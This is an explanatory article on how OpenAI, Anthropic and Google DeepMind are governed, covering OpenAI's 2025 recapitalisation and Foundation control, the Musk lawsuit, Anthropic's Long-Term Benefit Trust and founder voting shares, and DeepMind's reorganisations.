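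The nonprofit's share of the company took longer to settle. In September Taylor put it at more than $100 billion in his *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025). The Japanese investor SoftBank could also reduce a planned investment if OpenAI did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, replacing the capped stakes with ordinary stock. The for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion at closing, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

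The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that level. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise from the closing valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth $5 trillion. The warrant gives the Foundation back part of the extreme upside it lost when OpenAI removed the profit cap.

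The OpenAI Foundation controls the company by holding all of its Class N shares. Anthropic also has shares called Class N, but those carry no votes. As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, only it can appoint the company's directors, and it can replace directors at any time. OpenAI set out these rights in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Under the same terms, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue most kinds of new stock that could vote for directors. Investors can therefore buy any amount of ordinary stock without gaining a say over who sits on the board.

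The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so it does not rule out removal by someone else. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, which limits the effect of this gap. A larger gap is that the Foundation's own board could give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or any material cut in its Class N rights. The memorandum does not require his consent, but he could go to court during the notice period.

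The nonprofit's board also lost the power, which it held under the old agreement, to cut Microsoft off from future technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft now keeps access through 2032, including to AGI models, and that an independent panel must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. In return, OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing from other cloud companies.

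### The safety rule and the committee behind it

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. However, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and forbids them to weigh stockholders' financial interests. For example, if delaying a risky model would cost the company $4 billion, directors may not count that loss against the delay.

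The rule excludes arguments about money but allows arguments about competition. A director who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its competitors could argue that falling behind them would be worse for humanity, so the mission favours release. That reasoning often leads to the same decision as the profit motive, and a court would find it very hard to tell which of the two the director had acted on.

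The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", and many decisions are partly commercial. Withholding a model that helps people build weapons is clearly a safety decision, but setting the budget for safety research is less clearly one. Not For Private Gain, which assessed the final terms in November 2025, points out that the attorneys general count every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee's members as a safety issue. On that reading, the committee can bring an unclear case under the rule by taking it up.

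The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. It oversees how OpenAI and its subsidiaries develop and release models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's own safety policy. The power to halt such a release is important because the company writes those thresholds and can change them.

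Because the committee is part of the charity but the company owns the models, the two organizations had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract and any material amendment. Kolter cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. This access addresses one of the old board's complaints, that executives controlled what it knew.

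The committee's independence still depends on the board that appoints it. The Foundation's directors can reduce the committee's authority if they give the attorney general advance notice. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI lists all three among the directors who also serve on the company's board, where they oversee the commercial success of the same products whose safety they judge on the committee.

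### Who owns OpenAI after the 2026 rounds

OpenAI sold a great deal of new stock in 2026, which should have reduced everybody else's percentage.

| Holder | At closing, October 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus the warrant | 25.8% (leaked table, April 2026) |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About 27% (accounts to June 2026) |
| SoftBank | Part of the other 47% | About 13% (November 2026) |
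| Current and former employees | Part of the other 47% | About 20% (leaked table, April 2026) |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 27%, is the best documented. om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) cites the company's quarterly report for March 2026, and CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* found the same number in Microsoft's annual report to June. 财闻's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) took SoftBank's figure from SoftBank's own results. The leaked table is much weaker evidence. Celebrity Net Worth's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Spreadsheet Reveals Ashton Kutcher Invested $30 Million* describes it as accurate but does not identify who confirmed it.

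The percentages are surprisingly stable. Investors who put $122 billion into a company worth $852 billion after their investment would own about 14% of it, which would cut a 26% stake to 22% and a 27% stake to 23%. Timing explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three instalments that ended on 1 October, and Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. The later round at $1.25 trillion would also have diluted older holders slightly, so the Foundation's stake is probably between 21% and 26%. Each percentage point is worth $12.5 billion at that valuation.

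The Foundation's stake could fall well below 20% and it could still appoint every director, because its control comes from the Class N shares rather than how much equity it holds.

### Whether the charity got a fair bargain

Critics of the settlement think the nonprofit received too little for what it gave up. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was left with about a quarter. He compares the improvement on the December 2024 plan to talking a mugger down to half your money.

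Whether he is right depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The old caps were never fully public, so this example uses an invented total of $2 trillion that investors and staff could together claim before everything else went to the nonprofit. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its life, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $260 billion with a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $8 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant brought, under the new ones. In this example, the old terms are better for the nonprofit once payouts pass about $2.7 trillion.

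The charity gave up its claim on profits above the cap, which would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, for a large stake that has value even if the company's success is ordinary. That looks like a poor trade if AGI could produce wealth on the scale the cap was designed for, as OpenAI's founders believed. Taylor replies that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", when money for safety and health research may do more good. Investors were also unwilling to keep funding the old structure at the scale OpenAI wanted, so keeping the cap might have left the nonprofit with a better claim on a much smaller company.

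The Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which The New York Times obtained, lists $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to more stock, valued at $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against harm from AI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the AI resilience programme, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

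The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its assets so far. Its grants came to $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. The approved sum is about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American requirement to pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. A slow start is understandable, because the Foundation had hardly any staff a year earlier and holds stock that it cannot easily sell while OpenAI is private.

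Grants are a poor measure of the Foundation. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that an equally important question is whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as its founders intended. The Foundation influences that through the board, but its wealth could make directors reluctant to halt a model over safety concerns. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $30 billion, or 30 times what it has approved in grants this year. The directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' interests in a safety decision, but the Foundation's stake also pays for its mission, so a director could sincerely believe that protecting the share price is charitable.

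The overlap between the two boards makes this worse. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and at the time of the settlement it said all except Kolter would also serve on the company's board. A second director had to give up the company seat by late October 2026, which still leaves six of eight on both boards. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and separate boards could end up in a fight like the one in 2023. But the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and if its own directors used that power, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Under the California terms, directors who sit on both boards take annual training in their duties, and the company's own compliance chief helps give that training.

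Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because it has never imposed its values on the business. The old board did try in 2023, but its failure arguably supports his view. None of the 2025 terms would stop employees from leaving together for a competitor. But the terms do make it easier for directors to learn about a danger and act on it without dismissing anyone. A committee that delays one model is less likely to cause a mass resignation than a board that removes a popular chief executive.

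If the Foundation's directors neglect these duties, almost no one except the two attorneys general can make them comply. California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, meet senior executives every quarter and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, but it binds only those two parties, so employees and members of the public cannot enforce it. Attorneys general are elected, have many other cases and may not understand a frontier model well enough to question a release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also expresses doubt about how effective the safeguards will be. The safeguards still go further than what OpenAI offered in December 2024. OpenAI agreed to them because the attorneys general could have blocked the deal.

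### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to get a court to undo the entire restructuring. He first sued in February 2024, and in August he filed the federal case that later went to trial. He claimed that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use a gift for its stated purpose. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken that trust and unjustly enriched themselves by using his money to build a commercial company. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

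Musk asked the court to send money back to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the 2025 recapitalisation. Gold and Delouya report that he sought more than $130 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the figure as $150 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without any promise that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit. They said he had pushed for a for-profit company himself and had left after failing to get control of it. They also pointed out that he now owned a competitor. Law professors Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard told the court they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had created around $200 billion of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News.

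The jury in Oakland decided the case on timing. A claimant has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Because Musk filed in August 2024, he was too late on the first claim if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before August 2021. He said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had waited too long. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

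The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether the charity got a fair price in the 2025 deal. The attorneys general agreed not to object to that deal, which is weaker than finding it fair. California's attorney general relied on information from OpenAI and reserved his rights. State law gives him ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, far longer than Musk had.

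The deadline is a problem for donors when a charity turns into a business by stages. The early stages may look harmless, as a capped subsidiary under a nonprofit board did to many people in 2019, and by the time the stakes are obvious, it may be too late to challenge those stages. Musk made a similar point after the verdict, calling it "a calendar technicality" and saying it would encourage people to loot charities. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported. xAI's appeal against OpenAI in the same court that summer is a separate case about trade secrets.

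## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive by itself. The founders gave Anthropic a more conventional board of directors and a separate group of outsiders that chooses some of the board's members but does not run the company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

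Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the structure, was less sure. She said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that Anthropic wanted stability above all, but that she could imagine a similar crisis there. Anthropic has since given its founders voting control as well, which makes a crisis like OpenAI's less likely, mainly because the outsiders have less power to start one.

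### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could already put safety ahead of profit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the company published in September 2023, explains that the law permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Directors who owe their seats to stockholders have a reason to keep stockholders happy. Anthropic therefore decided to have people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

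The trustees elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's outside lawyers described the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones. This schedule gave Anthropic time to see how the trustees behaved before they could elect a majority of the board.

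The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to replace their directors or press them to object.

Anthropic intends the trust to have five members, who may not have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's executives picked the first group, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post. The group included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

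Shah now chairs the trust. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, has also joined. When Anthropic announced his appointment, he said the outcome of AI would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

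Anthropic's trustees have less financial reason to oppose delaying a model than the directors of the OpenAI Foundation do. The Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a delay can make the charity poorer. The trust's Class T stock pays nothing and the trustees own no other shares, so neither they nor the trust lose money if Anthropic delays a model.

### The board before the listing

By 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats. According to loops, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors holding preferred stock from earlier funding rounds elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trustees filled the other four seats. Three of their choices were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

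The trustees' fourth director, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, leaving the board with three directors whom the trustees had chosen and three whom they had not. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, but they had still not done so in early October. Under the charter at the time, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, he and the two other directors could therefore outvote the trust's three.

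The ban on owning stock covers the trustees but not the directors they choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Hastings held 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. A charitable fund he set up was also interested in buying up to $300 million of stock. Hastings could not spend the fund's money on himself, and his own holding is small for a billionaire. Still, a director with shares has some of the incentives the founders wanted to shield the trustees from.

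### The five classes of stock

Before the listing, Anthropic changed its charter to give the founders voting control. The Anthropic prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
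| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Class N stock generally becomes Class A when a partner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the number of voting shares held by outsiders could rise sharply if a partner sold a large stake.

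That would not threaten the founders, because the Class F share's vote count adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total. If 7 billion Class A shares can vote on a proposal, the Class F share carries slightly more than 7 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries slightly more than 8 billion. Founders with ordinary super-voting stock, such as shares with ten votes each, lose influence when the company issues new stock or when they sell their own. Anthropic's founders can sell shares without giving up any of the 50.1%, as long as enough of them remain eligible.

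Anthropic borrowed the idea of founder voting control from the software company Palantir, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Palantir's version gives three founders just under half of the votes. Anthropic calls its combination of founder control and a trust unprecedented among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

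The listing also changed who chooses the directors whom the trust does not elect. Preferred investors used to have a seat of their own. Under the structure in the prospectus, stockholders as a whole elect these directors, and the founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them choose all three.

### Why Anthropic is a controlled company

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of the board. It therefore needs neither a mostly independent board nor independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors, but it must still have an independent audit committee.

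Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Anthropic created the trust to give outsiders power over the board, yet that power allows a founder to sit on a committee normally reserved for independent directors. Her seat matters because the committee has a say over one of the trust's appointments.

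### A shareholder proposal that the founders oppose

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic stop training larger models until an outside evaluator approves, and the founders oppose it. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains. Even if every other stockholder supports the proposal, it loses by 50.1% to 49.9%.

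The real margin would be larger, because the founders also own Class A shares. Those shares give each founder about 1.6% of the company's total votes, according to Financial Express, or about 11% for all seven. If they vote together, they have about 61% of the votes.

Four of the founders can also defeat the proposal if the other three support it. The four would control the whole Class F share and add 6.4% of the vote from their own stock, so the proposal would lose by at least 56.5% to 43.5%. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, so these four would own about 6%.

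Outside stockholders could decide the matter if the founders failed to reach a majority, for example if one had left and the other six split evenly. The Class F votes would then generally be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If 70% of the Class A votes were in favour, 70% of the Class F votes would be too.

Most shareholder proposals in the United States only advise the board, so Anthropic would not have had to stop training even if the pension fund had won the vote. The founders' votes matter more when stockholders must approve a merger or a change to the charter. But under Delaware law, the board normally has to approve either one first. If the trust's directors held four of the seven seats and all voted against selling the company, the founders could not force the sale with their votes as stockholders.

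### The trust's fourth director

The trustees can fill only three of their four seats on their own. They need the nominating committee's consent to fill the fourth, and employees break any deadlock with their Class E votes. Before the filing became public, Business Standard reported only that employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, says that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

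If the trustees nominate a safety researcher who has argued for a long pause in training and the committee refuses, the trustees can look for someone more acceptable to the founders or try to win the staff's support. OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly backed the chief executive against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might be more divided, since many of them joined because they worry about AI. But they also own stock and work for the founders, who start with a clear advantage.

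If the trustees lose, they have three directors of their own choosing on a board of seven. They still formally elect a fourth, but it will be someone the founders or the staff were willing to accept. Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments, which he thinks weakens the trust.

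There is a reasonable case for the rule, because a small group that elects its own successors could also drift away from the mission, and a check on one seat gives the company some protection against that. But the trust now lacks a dependable majority in a serious disagreement with the people who run the company, which is the situation Anthropic created it for.

### Removing Dario or Daniela Amodei

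Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and a director. The trustees cannot dismiss either of them from their executive jobs. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap so in 2023, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trustees also cannot remove them as directors if the Amodeis still hold seats that stockholders generally elect, as they did before the listing. The founders decide who fills those seats.

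If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei had concealed a serious danger and wanted him to leave, they would have to work through the board, which can replace the chief executive. Removing him would take four votes on a full board, and the three directors elected by the founders would probably oppose it. All four of the trust's directors would then have to agree, including the one who may owe the seat to a compromise with the founders.

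The trustees cannot order the four directors to vote for dismissal, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgement. If one of them refuses, the trustees can replace that director and hope that the successor agrees. They can do this freely for three of the four seats, but the nominating committee can object to a replacement for the fourth. While that seat is empty, the vote is likely to be tied at three to three, which would leave Amodei in his job.

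Even a successful dismissal might not last. Amodei would remain a director, since the founders could keep him on the board. The other founders include Anthropic's chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect, and they could threaten to resign with him. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, more than Anthropic's trustees would have, but they still gave way to a similar threat.

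The founders cannot easily remove the trust's directors either. Only the trust can elect or remove them, and the Class F share carries no votes in those elections. In a lasting dispute, the trustees and the founders could each count on three seats, and the outcome would depend on the fourth trust-elected director. The trustees would do well to choose that person before a dispute begins.

### When the founders leave

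The founders' control can end while Anthropic continues as a public company. According to Libnanews, the main trigger is having fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing. This takes about a year and a half in total, which leaves time to prepare. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The conditions for remaining eligible matter as much as the number of founders required. Business Standard reported that at least three founders would have to keep a minimum number of shares. The founders are unlikely to fall below any plausible minimum soon, since each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth about $280 million, and kept close to 240 million.

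Once the Class F share is gone, Class A stockholders will choose the directors outside the trust's control. Stockholders will not be able to replace all of these directors at once, because Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size and hold elections for one group each year, for three-year terms. According to KSL, most large American companies have moved to electing the whole board every year, since directors who face frequent elections pay more attention to stockholders.

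A staggered board slows down a hostile buyer. A buyer that acquired most of the Class A stock and wanted to end Anthropic's safety research would need up to three years to win all the seats open to stockholders. Even then, it would not have a board majority if the trust's rights were intact.

Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. "Run" slightly overstates their role, since they choose directors and do not manage the business. But the trust would then have the most influence over the board, and no stockholder would have comparable power.

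Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on who the trustees are at the time. The present trustees will have chosen some of them, directly or indirectly. Future trustees might favour caution more or less than the founders do.

### How the trust can change or end

From the beginning, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and allowed for changes to it. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trustees gained the right to elect more directors.

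Anthropic did not publish the percentages, which was a serious omission because a requirement of 95% would protect the trust against almost anyone, while 60% might let a few large investors abolish it. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the trust agreement could leave the trustees with no real power, even if nobody intended that.

In October 2026, shortly before the S-1 appeared, loops examined the company's charter and found no way around the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trustees and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any way to abolish the trust over the trustees' objections therefore had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might require the trustees to choose directors in particular ways. loops asked Anthropic to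 publish both and thought the listing might lead to their publication.

Anthropic has since replaced the charter that loops read with the one it adopted for its listing, which includes the Class F share. If the stockholders' power to override the trustees survived, it matters whether the founders' special votes count towards the supermajority. If they do and the requirement is two-thirds, the founders already have about 61% and would need fewer than six percentage points from everyone else. If only Class A votes count, the founders have about 22% and would need far more support from other stockholders.

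The trustees also have legal duties, but few people can enforce them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post, the trust agreement lets Anthropic enforce them, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This could help if the trustees were corrupt or ignored the trust's purpose. But members of the public who think the trustees are too timid can't enforce the duties, and the company and its stockholders are the least likely to complain about timid trustees.

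Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the Class T stock ceases to exist or that somebody with no commitment to the mission gains control of it. According to KSL, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If such a person did gain control, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. This is a modest safeguard, because those provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom.

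### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

Anthropic's main argument for founder control is that investors might otherwise force it to abandon its mission. The founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the draft prospectus quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also warned that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests and lower the value of its stock.

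The structure protects Anthropic well from investors. A fund that wants higher profits cannot win a vote on its own, and a hostile buyer would have to persuade the founders. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price within days of the listing. A Financial Times analysis, summarised in Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, concluded that a weak share price might do little to change management's priorities after so large a fundraising.

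The same votes also protect the founders when investors are right. If stockholders noticed that a chief executive had become reckless, or that the company had covered up a failure, they could do very little about it. The Straits Times cites Meta as a warning. Meta's founder has voting control, and the company resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

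Gill Whitehead argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have all replaced ordinary checks on powerful executives with rules of their own design, at a time when nobody knows what risks AI will bring. She concedes that ordinary checks have a mixed record, since most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met good governance standards on paper. That record is a fair reason to try something else, but it does not show that founder control works better.

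Seven founders are harder to capture than one. Each has an equal vote, so Dario Amodei needs three others to agree before he can use the Class F share, while a single founder with the same control could act alone. This is an advantage if the seven think independently.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* doubts that they do. Former employees told its columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk to colleagues. The founders have also stayed together since they left OpenAI, and one of them is Amodei's sister. None of this proves groupthink, because people who agree may have good reasons. But a group that has worked together for so long is a weaker check than seven strangers would be, and outsiders cannot see how its members vote.

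### The founders' money

The founders' wealth complicates the claim that they can resist commercial pressure. Each had about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. If they held back a model and the share price fell by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion, far more than any salary or bonus the decision might cost them.

The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. A founder with $20 billion who keeps the pledge would have about $4 billion left, so a 10% fall in the equity's value would cost that founder about $400 million. The pledge therefore makes the personal incentive much weaker. But the charities would lose the other $1.6 billion, and a founder who cares about them might find that harder to accept than a personal loss. People who already have billions may in any case care more about winning or their reputation than about a few billion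 more.

Anthropic has separately committed, as a company, to give 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. At the $1.3 trillion valuation from the first day of trading, those shares would be worth about $65 billion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts that Dario Amodei has cited the contribution as evidence that Anthropic accepts real costs for the public good. Mowshowitz agrees that it was costly.

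The fund's 5% stake in Anthropic is a large gift, though much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. It does little for safety governance, because the fund can pay for research or help people who lose their jobs to AI, but its stake does not let it block the release of a model.

### What the trustees know about AI

The trustees have impressive careers in public health, national security, law and economics. Anthropic's founders worried most that people could lose control of a very capable AI system, but a business ethics professor who writes on LessWrong as spokeydoke found that the trust had less expertise in this danger than in other subjects. The professor noted a partial exception in Bernanke, who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body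 but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic could answer that the trustees only choose directors, which requires recognising good judgement and integrity. Bernanke, who has led an institution through a crisis, may be better at that than a machine learning researcher. The trustees can ask technical experts hired by the company for advice.

This would be more convincing if the directors had the missing expertise. Hastings built a video streaming company, Narasimhan runs a drug company and Liddell worked in corporate finance and government. Narasimhan's experience is the most relevant, since a drug company has to show that a product is safe before selling it. But none of the three has worked as an AI researcher. To judge whether a model is dangerous, they depend heavily on what Anthropic's executives and staff tell them, as OpenAI's outside directors did in 2023.

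Anthropic's trustees could reduce this problem by giving their next open seat to someone who can read a safety evaluation and tell what is missing from it. They control three of their seats outright, so they could make some of these appointments without the founders' permission.

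## AI development inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their safety arrangements into the charter of the company that trains the models. A lab inside a larger company usually has no meaningful charter of its own. Its head works for the parent company, which can withdraw a promise of independence whenever it chooses. Google DeepMind spent years trying to get a firmer guarantee.

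### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had asked for an ethics board to oversee the technology and for a ban on military use. Google agreed to set up the board, but neither company ever published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it did anything.

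The founders then asked for a separate legal structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made little sense given how much it had invested, and its parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

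Google's argument about money had merit. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. An independent DeepMind would have needed another backer, and OpenAI, which started out independent, took Microsoft's money that same year and came to depend on it. But DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have refused it. As far as outsiders know, they settled for a promise about a board and got no right to appoint its members or to leave if Google ignored it.

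The ban on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, dropping a pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Hassabis argued in the announcement, which he co-wrote, that democracies should lead in AI. He may well have changed his mind, but the head of a Google division would find it hard to object in public.

### DeepMind moves closer to Google's products

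In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined group and Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist. The group released the first Gemini models that December. In October 2024, Google moved the team behind the Gemini chatbot app into the group.

Hassabis lost the argument about independence but gained influence inside Google. Search, Android and Google's office software use his group's models, and Google would struggle to replace him. This dependence also makes it harder for him to hold a model back, because the teams that build those products are waiting for it.

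Google reorganised DeepMind again in 2026. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told DeepMind's teams about a set of changes (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Later that month, Digitimes reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

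Moving reviewers out of the group they review can make them more independent, which is why internal auditors don't usually report to the managers they audit. But a policy department has to defend the company to governments, so it has its own reasons to dislike bad news about a model. Being in a different part of the company may also make it harder for the team to get early access to models. Whether the move did any damage depends on that access and on who can overrule the team, and neither is public.

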